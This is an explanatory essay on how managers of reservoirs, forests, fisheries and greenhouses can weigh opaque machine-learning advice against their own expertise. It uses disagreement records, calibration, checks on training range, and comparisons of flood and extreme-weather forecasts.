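# When decision-makers should follow or override opaque machine advice that conflicts with their expertise

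## The choice and what is at stake

Managers of rivers, forests, fisheries, farms and nature reserves have used computer models for decades. Many newer models learn patterns from data instead of using equations written by scientists, and their output comes without reasons that a manager could check. This matters little unless the output conflicts with what the manager would otherwise have done. The manager then has to choose between a calculation that nobody in the office can follow and a judgment based on years of work with the same land or water.

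In a hypothetical case, a reservoir stores irrigation water for nearby farms and protects a town downstream from floods. Forecasters expect a storm within days. A computer system that uses weather forecasts and river gauges recommends holding the water, without an explanation. The manager, who has run the dam for many years, would release some now to make room for the storm. If the manager releases water and the storm is weak, the farms lose water they needed for the summer. If the manager holds it and the storm is strong, the reservoir fills and staff must spill water when the river below the dam is already high. The manager's decision should depend on how often the system has been right in earlier disagreements and how much harm each mistake would do.

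The details of the case are made up, but South Korea's flood plan for the summer of 2026 includes releases of this kind, according to Asia Business Daily's *Reservoirs to Preemptively Release 1 Billion Tons Ahead of Heavy Rains* (2026). Operators lower the water before a downpour so that the reservoirs have room for the rain.

*Opaque advice* is a forecast, classification or recommended action that a machine derives in a way the user cannot follow. To *override* it is to take a different action from the one the machine recommends or, if the machine gives only a forecast, from the one the forecast supports.

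### Four outcomes

Cases in which the manager and the machine agree reveal nothing about how far the manager relies on it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore defines reliance as a conditional probability,

Pr[a = y_AI | y_AI ≠ y_H],

where a is the action the person finally takes, y_AI the machine's recommendation and y_H the human one. A manager whose actions match the system's advice nine times in ten may have shared its view all nine times. The same restriction gives the *disagreement record*, which is how often the machine, and how often the expert, proved right in past cases where they differed.

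Once the two differ, the manager can follow or override, and the machine can be right or wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) builds its measures on these four combinations. Two of them are errors. *Over-reliance* means following machine advice that is wrong when one's own judgment was right; *under-reliance* means rejecting machine advice that is right when one's own judgment was wrong. Here is how the four play out at the reservoir, and for an equally invented forester who suspects beetles in a stand of spruce that a model has graded healthy:

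| Outcome | Reservoir: machine recommends holding | Spruce stand: machine grades it healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Follow, machine right | The storm is weak; the farms keep irrigation water that a release would have cost them | The owner keeps years of timber growth that an early felling would have cut off |
| Follow, machine wrong (over-reliance) | The reservoir fills, and the spill floods fields and houses in the valley | Beetles breed in the stand and kill spruce in the stands around it |
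| Override, machine wrong | The release costs some stored water; the town stays dry | The owner loses one stand; the neighbouring ones survive |
| Override, machine right (under-reliance) | The farms run short in late summer and lose part of the crop | The owner fells sound spruce before it has reached its full value |

In both columns the machine advises doing nothing. If it had advised a release or a felling, the losses from following and overriding would be swapped, so neither is inherently the cautious option.

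Over many cases, the four outcomes yield two rates: how often people switched to the machine's answer when it was right and they were wrong, and how often they kept their own answer when they were right and the machine was wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* calls these relative AI-reliance and relative self-reliance. Both are necessary, because someone who always follows the machine scores perfectly on the first and zero on the second. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, uses as its standard the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

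That standard can be used only in hindsight. On the evening before the storm, the manager does not know which row of the table applies, and a sensible choice can still lead to a bad outcome. Beforehand, the manager can use a *follow threshold*. When the probability that the machine is right exceeds this threshold, following its advice has a lower expected loss than overriding it. If a flood would do far more harm than a dry summer, the threshold for following advice to hold the water is high.

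The table also simplifies by assuming two options, one of them right. Gates can be partly opened, so the best release may lie between the machine's recommendation and the manager's own choice, in which case both are wrong.

### Forecasts, classifications and recommended actions

When a dam manager and a machine disagree about how much water will flow into a reservoir by Friday, the actual inflow will show which forecast was closer, however the manager sets the gates. Forecasts are also the kind of opaque advice that dam operators have documented best. The Department of the Interior's *Data Driven Streamflow Forecasting* describes a contest in the United States in which entrants issued river-flow forecasts every day for a year and the organisers checked them against the actual flows. Several machine-learning methods beat the standard forecasts, and a private company, Upstream Tech, came first.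 The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs many of the dams in the western states, has since begun testing the company's product. Yachnin (2025), in *Reclamation taps AI in bid to improve water forecasts*, reported a $680,000 contract for ten-day forecasts of reservoir inflow. A December 2025 poster co-written by Bureau staff, Upstream Tech's *Integration and Evaluation of Operational Machine Learning Hydrological Forecasts in Reclamation Regions*, lists 20 sites in 13 river basins, including Folsom Lake in California, where the forecasts are used for flood control. The contest is better evidence than the poster, since the vendor hosts the poster and chose its highlights. But the contest compared machines with standard forecasts on average, so it doesn't show whether the machine or an experienced dam manager is more likely to be right when they disagree.

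The forecasts in the Bureau's trial are probabilities, so their relevant quality is *calibration*, or how closely the stated probabilities match how often the predicted events occur. If a well-calibrated system gives a 30 percent chance of high inflow on a hundred occasions, high inflow should follow on about thirty of them.

A system's reliability can also differ from one output to another. *AIFL* (Taccari, Tazi and colleagues, 2026) tests a machine-learning model of river flow that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts built for live forecasting. In tests on about 2,000 river basins from 2021 to 2024, the model gave no false alarms for floods up to the size that occurs once in fifty years on average. It missed some floods, especially the rarest. A manager therefore has little reason to doubt an alarm from this model, but one who expects an extreme flood when the model gives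 no alarm may well be right.

Disagreement about a forecast doesn't have to lead to disagreement about whether to open the gates. The manager can accept that a high inflow is unlikely and still release water, because a flood would be so much worse than a shortage.

When a machine classifies something, the fact already exists and someone can go and check it. Sweden's forest agency, Skogsstyrelsen, publishes a risk map for the spruce bark beetle, which has killed roughly 34 million cubic metres of Swedish spruce since the 2018 drought. The map divides most of the country into ten-metre squares and grades each from 0 to 100, with 75 and above as high risk. *AI helps forest owners fight the spruce bark beetle* (2025), by Metria, the company that made the map, mentions artificial intelligence among the methods behind the map's 2020 version. Skogsstyrelsen's *Produktbeskrivning* (2024) names the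 main risk factors, such as large timber volumes, dry ground, clear-cut edges and earlier attacks, but gives no weights, so a forester cannot work out why one square scores 80 and the next 45.

In this case, the forester and the map may not conflict. *Early warning systems for European spruce bark beetle* (Åsberg, 2025) points out that the map grades how attractive a place is to the beetle and contains nothing about how many beetles are there now, so a forester who finds none in a high-risk square has not shown that the map is wrong. Skogsstyrelsen reports that most attacks occur in forests graded high risk, but most of those forests could still escape attack in a given year. This finding is enough to justify using the map to decide where to search, as the agency intends, but is far too weak to justify felling a stand.

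A recommended action (a release, a catch quota, a patrol route) is the hardest kind of advice to dispute because it combines a prediction with a ranking of what matters. The invented system may expect the same storm as the manager and still advise holding water if its designers gave irrigation more weight than the manager does, and more data will not resolve that disagreement. In *Meeting the moment*, a survey of forestry decision tools, Manley, Povak and colleagues (2026) argue that machine learning can improve inferences about how a forest behaves but cannot by itself supply the values and objectives that a decision needs.

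It is also harder to establish who was right about an action, because nobody observes the result of the one not taken. Dam staff can at least use the measured inflow afterwards to compute how high the water would have risen had they acted differently, but a ranger cannot know what snares lay along a route they didn't walk. *Generative AI Against Poaching* (2025) describes a way around this problem in trials planned for parks in Uganda and Nigeria. Rangers will patrol areas that a model has graded as high, medium and low risk, with similar effort in each and without seeing the grades, and the researchers will count the snares found per kilometre. They plan to compare the model's guidance with the rangers' own intuition only if these trials succeed.

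Operators' documents describe few systems that go as far as the one in the invented reservoir case. Digital GARAM+, a platform run by South Korea's state water company, K-water, simulates floods and releases. K-water places it at level three, simulation, on the company's own five-level scale, where level five is autonomous operation. Staff at Namgang Dam used the platform during the heavy rains of 2025 to look for flood risks in downstream villages while they weighed gate openings, according to company statements in Asia Business Daily's *Precise Decisions for Even 1cm Water Level Change*. The staff still chose the release. Financial News' *13 Deaths Annually Due to Floods Over 10 Years* (2025) reports a government plan for an AI-based dam discharge system, which comes closer to the reservoir case.

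### Where the opacity comes from

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, list size or complexity, deliberate concealment and the user's lack of technical training among the reasons a system can be opaque. It helps to know which of them applies, because the remedies differ. Nobody, including its designers, can hold a model with millions of numerical weights in mind, and no contract or course will change that. If the system is opaque because its workings are kept secret, a buyer can negotiate for access, as when a water agency demands documentation before it buys. A manager who lacks the training can take a course or ask a colleague who has it.

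Opaque machine advice existed before machine learning. For more than a decade, the US Forest Service based its ten-year forest plans on FORPLAN, a program that used linear programming to find the best allocation of resources under given constraints. Although people had written every equation, the models were so large that the agency could not explain their solutions to the public, and it had largely stopped using them by the late 1990s. Manley and colleagues attribute this to a lack of political and social acceptance of black-box solutions and do not suggest that the plans were wrong.

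In practice, then, a user who cannot see the machine's reasoning has no rational way to resolve a disagreement with it, which Hatherley and colleagues call the reconciliation problem. Two engineers who differ over a release can question each other until one of them discovers a fact the other had missed. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied radiologists who could not question a machine this way, in three departments of a single American hospital. In all three, the machine's results often diverged from the radiologists' first judgments, came without reasons, and left the radiologists less certain than before. Only the lung cancer specialists regularly worked the results into their diagnoses, which took them a good deal of time. Those who assessed breast cancer and bone age mostly ignored the machine or accepted its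 output without much reflection.

The reconciliation problem looks too pessimistic as a general claim. A manager can have good grounds for following or overriding a system without knowing how it works, and Hatherley and colleagues note that figures on its reliability can help justify either choice. Whether an explanation attached to the output adds anything is a separate dispute. An organisation can also arrange an *independent tie-break*, in which a second expert who has not seen the machine's advice decides when the first expert and the machine disagree.

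### What is particular to natural resources

Most research on such disagreements comes from settings where the correct answer becomes known fairly soon. A biopsy, for example, can settle a radiologist's case within weeks. Outcomes in natural resource management usually take longer to appear than those of the storm at the invented reservoir. A quota may take several breeding seasons to show its effect on a fish stock, and a choice of tree species may take decades, so the model, and perhaps the manager, will have changed before the result is known.

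Some losses are also permanent. An old forest does not grow back within a career, and a local population of animals may never return, whereas the reservoir can refill next winter. When only one of the two errors, wrongly following the advice or wrongly overriding it, would cause a permanent loss, the track records of the machine and the expert are a poor guide by themselves.

Conditions also drift. Manley and colleagues report that nearly a quarter of California's 13 million hectares of forest has burned in the last ten years, and they expect historical patterns to hold less and less. A model built on those patterns may end up *outside the training range*, in conditions unlike those in its training data. A routine change of input data can have the same effect. The European river-flow model's makers first trained it on forty years of reconstructed past weather, then had to retrain it on real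 forecasts, because models of this type can lose much of their skill when they move from tidy historical data to live data. Drift can also make a manager's judgment less reliable, because experience is a record of past conditions too, and a storm larger than any in the data is probably larger than any the manager has seen.

Measurements that could show whether the machine or the expert was right are often missing. Manley and colleagues describe environmental monitoring on public land as chronically underfunded. *Reflections from the Workshop on AI-Assisted Decision Making for Conservation* (Xu, Rolf and colleagues, 2023) reports that data with confirmed labels are scarce in conservation. Sometimes the decision destroys the evidence. The forestry company Stora Enso told Åsberg that it cannot say how much of its timber the beetles had damaged, because it often harvests entire stands once it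 finds an attack. A forester who overrides a "healthy" grade by felling the whole stand may never learn how many of the trees were healthy.

Finally, much of what people know about a place is unwritten. Åsberg's interviewees at Södra, an association of forest owners, had tried satellites, drones and even flights to catch scent molecules, but found that only the slow method of walking the ground to look for bore dust and entry holes worked for early detection. Such a walk can provide *private information*, a relevant fact that the expert knows and the machine was not given. This is the best reason an expert can have for an override. But Lebovitz and colleagues observe that experts cannot always put what they know into words. A manager who senses that the river is about to rise but cannot say why is asking others to trust a judgment without an explanation, much as they would have to trust the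 machine's. In both cases, the remaining evidence is how past disagreements between the manager and the machine turned out.

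## Checking who has been right when the two disagreed

When the manager in the invented reservoir case disagrees with the advice system, he or she needs to know how often the system was right in past disagreements. A supplier may instead report its overall accuracy, the share of all cases in which it was right. Suppose that the system gave the right advice for 85 percent of past storms, and that the manager's own judgment was right for 75 percent. The 85 percent doesn't show how likely the system is to be right when the two disagree, because it includes every storm on which they agreed, and many of those were easy. A system that recommended holding the water every day of the year would be right on nearly all of them, because most days bring no flood, but it would be no help before a storm.

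### From overall accuracy to the disagreement record

Let a be the machine's overall accuracy, h the expert's, and c the share of cases in which both were right. The machine alone was then right in a − c of all cases, and the expert alone in h − c. If there are only two options and one of them is right, every disagreement falls into one of these two groups, so the machine is right in

(a − c) / (a + h − 2c)

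of the disagreements.

Suppose the reservoir's invented records cover 200 storms. The machine was right on 170 of them (a = 0.85), the manager on 150 (h = 0.75), and both on 140 (c = 0.70). So only the machine was right on 30 storms, and only the manager was right on 10. In those 40 disagreements, the machine was right 75 percent of the time and the manager 25 percent, even though the manager was right on 75 percent of all storms.

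The result depends heavily on c, which suppliers have little reason to report. If the two made mistakes independently, c would be 0.85 × 0.75, or about 0.64, and the machine would be right in about 65 percent of disagreements. The table holds both accuracies fixed and varies only how much the mistakes overlap.

| How the mistakes overlap | Both right | Only machine right | Only manager right | Both wrong | Machine's share of disagreements |
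|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong about the same storm | 60% | 25% | 15% | 0% | 62.5% |
| Independent mistakes | 64% | 21% | 11% | 4% | 65% |
| Invented reservoir | 70% | 15% | 5% | 10% | 75% |
| Manager never right alone | 75% | 10% | 0% | 15% | 100% |

Shared mistakes strengthen the case for the machine. Its lead over the manager is 20 storms in every row, but the more mistakes the two have in common, the less often they disagree, so the same lead makes up a larger part of the disagreements. As a formula, the machine's share is ½ + (a − h)/2d, where d is the share of all cases in which the two disagree. If the expert were more accurate, shared mistakes would strengthen the expert's case in the same way.

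Some overlap in mistakes is likely whenever both parties read the same weather forecast and gauges, which also makes their agreement less reassuring. At the invented reservoir, the manager and the machine agreed about 160 storms and were both wrong about 20 of them, or one in eight. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have been wrong about roughly one in eighteen of the storms they agreed on.

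The formula works only if both accuracies come from the same set of cases, so a manager can't combine a supplier's figure from other rivers with their own figure from one dam. The manager must also have made each judgment before seeing the advice, because otherwise h partly measures the machine's accuracy. The formula applies only when there are two options. With three or more, the manager and the machine can both be wrong when they disagree, so the manager has to count past cases directly, with a separate column for "neither".

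### People and models managing the same resource

Counts of this kind are hard to find for natural resources. The nearest substitute is a test in which people and models manage the same resource under the same conditions. *Human judgment vs. theoretical models for the management of ecological resources* (Holden and Ellner, 2016) reports one with college students and a simulated fishery. On each turn of a browser game, a student decided how many tons to catch, then saw how many were left. Students were scored on their total profit. The game stored each student's random sequence of good and bad years, so the researchers could replay the same years with a model setting the catch, which nobody can do with a real fish stock.

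They used four kinds of model. The first, a control, had the true equations and parameter values. The second had the true equations but estimated the parameters from the data as the game went on. The third used the wrong equation for how the stock regrows. The fourth was used in a second game, about salmon, and ignored the ages of the fish even though age mattered in that game.

In the first game, about herring, students earned on average 65.4 percent of what the control earned. Most earned less than the models that had to estimate their parameters, even those with the wrong equation. In the salmon game, the average student earned 63.6 percent of the control's profit, while a model that included age but had to estimate its parameters earned 98.4 percent. A badly flawed model that ignored age earned only 72.3 percent, but it still did better than 66 percent of the 172 students.

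In the worst of the other 34 percent of runs, the model that ignored age left very few fish in the water, crashed the stock and earned less than the least successful student. Among the students, 45 percent overfished the herring and 55 percent underfished it, whereas the models' failures were almost always overfishing. Even the herring model with the right equations sometimes failed. It tended to fail when the random swings were large and the student had left about the same amount of fish on every practice turn, so the data showed little about how the stock would behave at other sizes. Holden and Ellner note that many real fisheries have this problem, because a stock that has been low for decades yields data only about low stocks.

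Applying the 66 percent to a fisheries biologist who disagrees with a neural network would be a mistake. The players were students with no pay or grade at stake, and only two of those in the herring game reported any experience of managing fisheries. The fish were simulated, and the models were short equations that anyone with the training could inspect. The students had only the numbers the models had, so they could not draw on private information. The experiment does support the narrower point that a manager who finds a flaw in a model has not yet shown that unaided judgment would do better.

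Accurate forecasts also don't guarantee good harvest decisions. *The Forecast Trap* (2021), another simulation study, argues that picking the model that forecasts most accurately can lead to worse management. This can happen when none of the models compared matches the true process and a model that gets the biology wrong can still imply the best policy. If the advice is a quota, the record should therefore cover how past quotas turned out as well as how accurately the system predicted the stock.

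In the first Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, a Dutch contest held in 2018, five teams each ran a 96-square-metre greenhouse compartment remotely for four months, using their own algorithms to set the heating, lighting and watering of a cucumber crop. Practising Dutch growers ran a sixth compartment. Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues (2019) report in *Remote Control of Greenhouse Vegetable Production with Artificial Intelligence* that the growers made a net profit of €21.18 per square metre. One team made €24.78, and the other four made between €7.38 and €20.03. The lowest-earning team had trouble with its remote connection and barely watered its plants for several days.

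Two years later the crop was cherry tomatoes, the season lasted about six months, and all five teams made more profit than the growers. *Cherry Tomato Production in Intelligent Greenhouses* (Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues, 2020) reports that the teams made profits of between €3.19 and €6.86 per square metre and the growers €3.10. (These profits are smaller than the listed income minus the listed costs, but the growers come last on either calculation.) The growers harvested about as much as the best team but had higher costs, partly because they used the most heat and partly because they doubled the number of stems near the end, which raised their labour bill.

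This is better evidence than the fishery game in one respect, because the people were professionals and the plants were real. But each party had only one compartment, so a gap of nine cents between the growers and the lowest-earning team could easily be luck. The contests also did not compare machines alone with people. The winning team of 2018 relied on rules its members had written from expert knowledge, and in 2020 every team kept people involved in decisions.

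The fourth contest, in 2024, came closest to running without human intervention. Maree, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Autonomous Greenhouse Cultivation of Dwarf Tomato* that the organisers locked the teams out of their own software for most of the season. One algorithm used a weighing scale to decide when to water. It stopped watering after a mix-up over the number of pots on the scale, and people had to step in. The organisers calculated that every compartment would have made more profit if harvested five to eleven days earlier. The contest cannot show whether growers or algorithms do better, because no growers took part and the compartment named "Reference" ran on the organisers' own algorithm.

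None of these results shows who was right in individual disagreements. A season's profit combines the effects of thousands of decisions, so a grower who was wrong about the lamps may still have been right about the pruning. Hemming and colleagues tried to separate such effects for the cucumber crop by swapping strategies between compartments in a simulation. The growers had held back on artificial light early on to prepare the plants for autumn, and the simulation suggested that they would have earned more with the winner's lighting and cropping strategy. But they lost fewer young fruits than any of the teams. For a grower who disagrees with a machine about light, the record on lighting is more useful than the final ranking.

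### Two flood-forecasting tests with opposite results

Tests of flood forecasts are closer to the reservoir case, because professional forecasters and machines predicted the same rivers. The forecasters ran a physics-based computer model and adjusted it when its results looked wrong to them, so the tests compared a machine alone with a person using a different machine.

Tran, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Forecasters-in-the-Loop in Real-Time Flood Forecasting*, compared machine-learning models with the actual forecasts of the California Nevada River Forecast Center. The forecasters did better on both overall river flow and flood alerts at lead times of up to 96 hours, even though the models could use the weather that actually occurred while the forecasters had to work from biased weather forecasts. According to Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, the data covered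 50 locations from 2012 to 2022, and the models could do better at very short lead times before their accuracy dropped.

McEachran, Ghosh and colleagues found nearly the reverse in *Knowledge‐Guided Machine Learning for Operational Flood Forecasting*. They compared a neural network with official forecasts by the US National Weather Service, which human experts also produce with a physics-based model. The experts were more accurate for the first 12 to 18 hours after issuing a forecast, and the network was significantly more accurate after that.

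The two studies imply opposite advice for a manager with a storm three days away. Their disagreement has several possible explanations, and more than one may be true.

One difference is that the tests used different models. McEachran and colleagues built a network with two parts. The first uses recent rain, temperature and river flow to estimate the current state of the catchment (the land that drains into the river), and updates this estimate as new measurements arrive. The second predicts the flow from that state. How wet the ground is now still affects the river days later, so a network with a good estimate of it should stay more accurate at long lead times than one without. The models in the Californian test may have estimated it less well.

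Differences in weather data may also have affected the results. In California the machines had the better inputs, so inputs cannot explain why the forecasters won. This makes the forecasters' win more impressive, and Tran and colleagues attribute the win to their ability to keep forecasts reliable when the rainfall input is poor. In the other test, better inputs could explain part of the network's success. If the network had the observed rain for the hours ahead and the experts had only predictions, its advantage would grow with lead time, which is the pattern McEachran and colleagues found. Before applying their result to live decisions, a reader would need to know which weather data each side had.

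The rivers probably differed too. An earlier version of the study, *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning for Interpretable Operational Flood Forecasting*, lists McEachran at the Weather Service's Central Region, which suggests rivers in the middle of the country. Many Californian floods start with a winter storm on steep mountains, where an error in the timing of the rain or the height of the snow line quickly becomes an error in the river forecast. On flatter land, water takes longer to reach the river, and the flow a few days ahead depends more on how much water is already in the ground. A forecaster's knowledge of local storms should therefore help more on steep rivers, and a network's estimate of stored water more on flat ones. This is a guess, but running both networks on both sets of rivers would test it.

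At the shortest lead times, small differences in information may decide who is right. The river's level an hour from now depends mostly on its level now, so whoever has the latest gauge reading, or notices that a gauge is faulty, has the advantage.

Both sides have drawn conclusions that are too broad, since each study covers only particular models on particular rivers. Tran and colleagues call human expertise irreplaceable in live forecasting, while the University of Minnesota's *AI model could revolutionize flood forecasting* (2026) suggests the opposite in its title. Neither result shows who was right more often when forecasters and models disagreed. One can have the lower average error and still be further from the truth in most disagreements, if the other is usually a little closer but occasionally misses by a lot.

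### Matching the record to the case

The relevant record is therefore one from similar cases. For the reservoir manager, that means the same river, a similar lead time, a storm of similar size, and the same version of the software with the same inputs. Season can matter as much as any of these. *Lettuce Production in Intelligent Greenhouses* describes the third greenhouse contest, in which teams tested their algorithms on a crop in late winter and then competed in early summer. Conditions were very different, so a record from the first crop would have been a doubtful guide to the second.

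Experienced forecasters already sort their cases. *Community HydroAgent* (2026) presents a system that is meant to formalize this habit, using large language models under fixed hydrological rules. The system groups a river's past floods by size before any storm. When a new flood begins, it searches for past events with similar rainfall, ground wetness and river conditions, and uses them to estimate a range for the flood's peak and total volume. In tests on the South Yamhill River, the observed peaks and volumes fell within the estimated ranges. A manager could use the same grouping to find the past disagreements that most resemble tonight's.

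Every condition shrinks the sample, however. Suppose that the manager expects an extreme storm and looks only at past disagreements about extreme storms. There are 12 of them among the 40, and the machine was right in 4. In the other 28 it was right 26 times. The overall figure of 75 percent was an average of two very different records, 93 percent for ordinary storms and 33 percent for extreme ones. (Models often do worse on extremes, for reasons that belong with the causes of disagreement.)

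With 4 right out of 12, the long-run rates reasonably compatible with the count run from about 14 to 61 percent, using a 95 percent Wilson interval. That range includes 50 percent, so the manager has not shown that the machine is the worse judge of extreme storms. However, the manager has good grounds to stop using the overall figure of 75 percent, which is outside the range. With 40 right out of 120, the interval would narrow to about 26 to 42 percent, but the manager would not see nearly that many extreme storms in a career.

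The manager can use both records by giving the ordinary storms less weight than the extreme ones. If each ordinary disagreement counts for a quarter of an extreme one, the 26 out of 28 become 6.5 out of 7. Adding the 4 out of 12 gives 10.5 out of 19, or 55 percent. At a tenth of the weight, the result is 45 percent. No formula gives the right weight, so the manager has to judge how similar the two kinds of storm are. Trying different weights shows whether the decision depends on that judgment. If following the advice requires the machine to be at least 80 percent likely to be right, both results are far too low, and the decision is the same at either weight.

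A manager who sorts the cases in enough ways, such as by month, wind direction and day of the week, will find a group in which the machine did badly by chance. The manager can avoid this by choosing the grouping before looking at who was right, and by having a physical reason for it. There is a clear physical reason to group by storm size.

A single success warrants the same caution as a small group. Taccari and colleagues report that their global river-flow model forecast a roughly one-in-twenty-year flood up to six days ahead. This is encouraging, but one success in one attempt is compatible with a long-run success rate as low as about 21 percent, by the same method.

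### When no record exists

With a new system there may be no past disagreements to check, but staff can replay old storms by running the system on the forecasts and gauge readings from the time to see what it would have recommended. The replay has to use the weather forecasts as they were issued, because using the rain that later fell would make the system look better than it is. It should also leave out storms from the system's training data, because the system was trained on their outcomes. Reconstructing the manager's judgment is harder, because the manager knows how each storm ended. A note written at the time is best. Without one, a colleague from another dam can judge the old cases with the dates and place names removed.

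Alternatively, the manager can let the system run for a season without acting on its advice. The manager writes down a decision before each storm, staff store the machine's recommendation unseen, and they compare the two afterwards. This requires little besides patience, although a quiet season may produce few disagreements worth counting.

Such a trial shows how often the two disagree even before any results are in. If the supplier's 85 percent accuracy and the manager's 75 percent both hold for this river, the machine is right in 75 percent of disagreements when they disagree about 20 percent of storms, and in 62.5 percent when they disagree about 40 percent. If they keep disagreeing about half the storms, at least one of the accuracy figures is too high, because two parties who are wrong about 15 and 25 percent of storms can disagree about at most 40 percent of them.

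Records from other places can fill part of the gap, if the manager gives them less weight for every difference in river, season and model. The two flood tests show how much less weight they may deserve. If nothing comparable exists, it is more honest to start from even odds than from the supplier's figure for overall accuracy or the manager's years of service. The manager may then learn more from the reason for the disagreement than from any count of who was right. If an upstream gauge has failed, for instance, the machine's advice is based on bad data, however good its record was before.

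## Finding out why the two disagree

Before relying on the count of who was right, the manager should look for a specific cause of tonight's disagreement. In *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022) call the time and effort that experts spend on advice that contradicts their judgment *reconciliation costs*. They warn that experts who find this effort too great may ignore useful advice or stop using the system. Their remedy is a system that gives advice only when the likely benefit outweighs the time and effort. A manager who cannot redesign the system can begin with the checks that take the least effort. The table lists five possible causes, roughly from easiest to hardest to check, with invented examples.

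| Cause | Example | Sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty or old input | A river gauge is stuck | The reading stays flat while neighbouring gauges rise | Correct the input and run the system again |
| Conditions outside the training range | A lake is warmer than in any year of the data | An input lies above or below every value in the training data | Set the overall record aside and look for tests in similar conditions |
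| Private information | A strike kept boats in port, and the model treats the small landings as a shortage of fish | The expert can name a fact that is missing from the inputs | Judge how strongly the fact bears on the case |
| Different objective | The system maximises yield, while the manager must also protect spawning | Both expect the same result but prefer different actions | Keep the forecast and make the choice separately |
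| Plain difference of judgment | Two views of how fast a forest will regrow after a fire | None of the other signs is present | Rely on the disagreement record |

### Faulty or old inputs

A stuck gauge is easy to spot, because a river rarely stays at exactly the same level through six hours of rain. Staff can compare the reading with the gauges upstream and downstream, or send someone to look at the water. Other faults produce numbers that look normal. The system may still be using yesterday's weather forecast, or a technician may have replaced a gauge that reports in feet with one that reports in metres. A risk map may grade a stand of spruce from a satellite picture taken before the trees were felled.

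Advice based on a faulty input can still be right. The machine may have recommended holding the water because of a false low reading, and holding may still be the better choice. But the manager has no reason to give the advice any weight until staff have corrected the input and run the system again. If the manager relied on the same gauge, their own judgment may need correcting too.

Staff should also sometimes check the inputs when they agree with the advice. If they look for faults only when they disagree, they will collect reasons to reject the machine and miss the faults behind advice they welcomed.

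### Conditions outside the training range

The simplest check is to compare tonight's inputs with the highest and lowest values in the training data, which a supplier can list on a single page. This catches a storm with more rain than any in the data, but it misses unusual combinations, such as heavy rain on deep snow when the data contain plenty of both but never together. A stricter check would test whether the conditions lie inside the region spanned by all past cases. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, explain that this is impractical for models with many variables because the computation becomes too large and nearly every new case would probably count as outside.

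Their own study used the simpler check to test whether machine-learning weather models do worse beyond their training range. They compared three such models with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They selected every case in 2020 in which the temperature or wind at a place on land broke the local record for that month from 1979 to 2017. Most of the models' training data came from those years. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, but each place and time counts separately, so one heatwave can account for many of them.

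Across all weather, most of the machine-learning models had smaller errors than HRES, a physics-based model, but for record-breaking events HRES had smaller errors at nearly all lead times. The machine-learning models' errors for these events grew almost in proportion to how far the event exceeded the previous record. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these models' forecasts are implicitly capped near the most extreme values in their training data. Physics-based models have no such cap, because their equations also hold for conditions beyond past records.

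That result depends on looking only at records that occurred. A model that forecast a record every day would do well on such a test, because its false alarms would not count. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with the first study, also counted false alarms, using forecasts for 2022. The table converts the study's rates into numbers per 100 heat records that occurred, averaged over lead times from one to ten days.

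| Model | Records forecast | Records missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 53 | 47 | 99 | 35% |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 | 50% |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 | 71% |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 | 50% |

HRES found about twice as many of the records as Aurora but raised nine times as many false alarms. The better model therefore depends on how a user weighs misses against false alarms. HRES did better on a score that ignores false alarms, but the machine-learning models did better at longer lead times on a score that penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss. Biegert and colleagues found that the forecasts held roughly the same amount of information about extremes, and that the models differed mainly in how readily they forecast an extreme.

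The difference comes largely from training. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a storm is equally likely to bring 40 or 120 millimetres of rain, and the local record is 100. The model will forecast the average, 80, which is below the record, even though the storm has a 50 percent chance of breaking it.

An alarm from Aurora deserves more weight than the lack of one, as with the European river-flow model. Aurora's alarms were right 71 percent of the time, but it missed 73 percent of heat records, so the absence of an alarm lowered the odds of a record by only about a quarter on average.

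Newer systems issue many forecasts at once, which show a range of possible outcomes instead of the average. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, compared four of them with the European Centre's physics-based equivalent, using a score that penalises both missed records and false alarms. Two days ahead, the four machine-learning systems had 18 to 34 percent lower error for heat records and 34 to 41 percent lower error for cold records. Ten days ahead, the advantage shrank to 2 to 10 percent for heat and 9 to 17 percent for cold. The results for wind were mixed, and the smallest of the four did 29 percent worse than the physics-based system at two days.

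Their study also weakens the argument for a cap. If researchers select events because they turned out to be extreme, even a perfect forecast of the average will fall short of them, and the gap will grow with how extreme they are. So errors that grow with the margin by which a record is broken do not prove that a model cannot go beyond its training data.

The newer systems' advantage also has limits. It rose to between 55 and 62 percent for the most extreme heat, but only 28 such cases occurred, and much of the gain came from fewer false alarms, as the physics-based system forecast such heat about eight times as often as it happened. When Van Velthoven and colleagues took a different dataset as the true weather, three of the four newer systems generally lost their advantage for heat that only just broke the record. Weather stations provide a more independent check. *Probabilistic AI models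 outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports that systems adapted to the European Centre's live data strongly outperformed the physics-based forecasts against station measurements, including on records.

None of these comparisons covers rain, which matters most at a reservoir. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) does include it. It applied the same statistical correction to all the forecasts and found two machine-learning models, GraphCast and FuXi, the most informative about extremes in most settings. However, the correction used the outcomes themselves, so the result shows what the forecasts could achieve with ideal adjustment, which a manager would not have had on the day.

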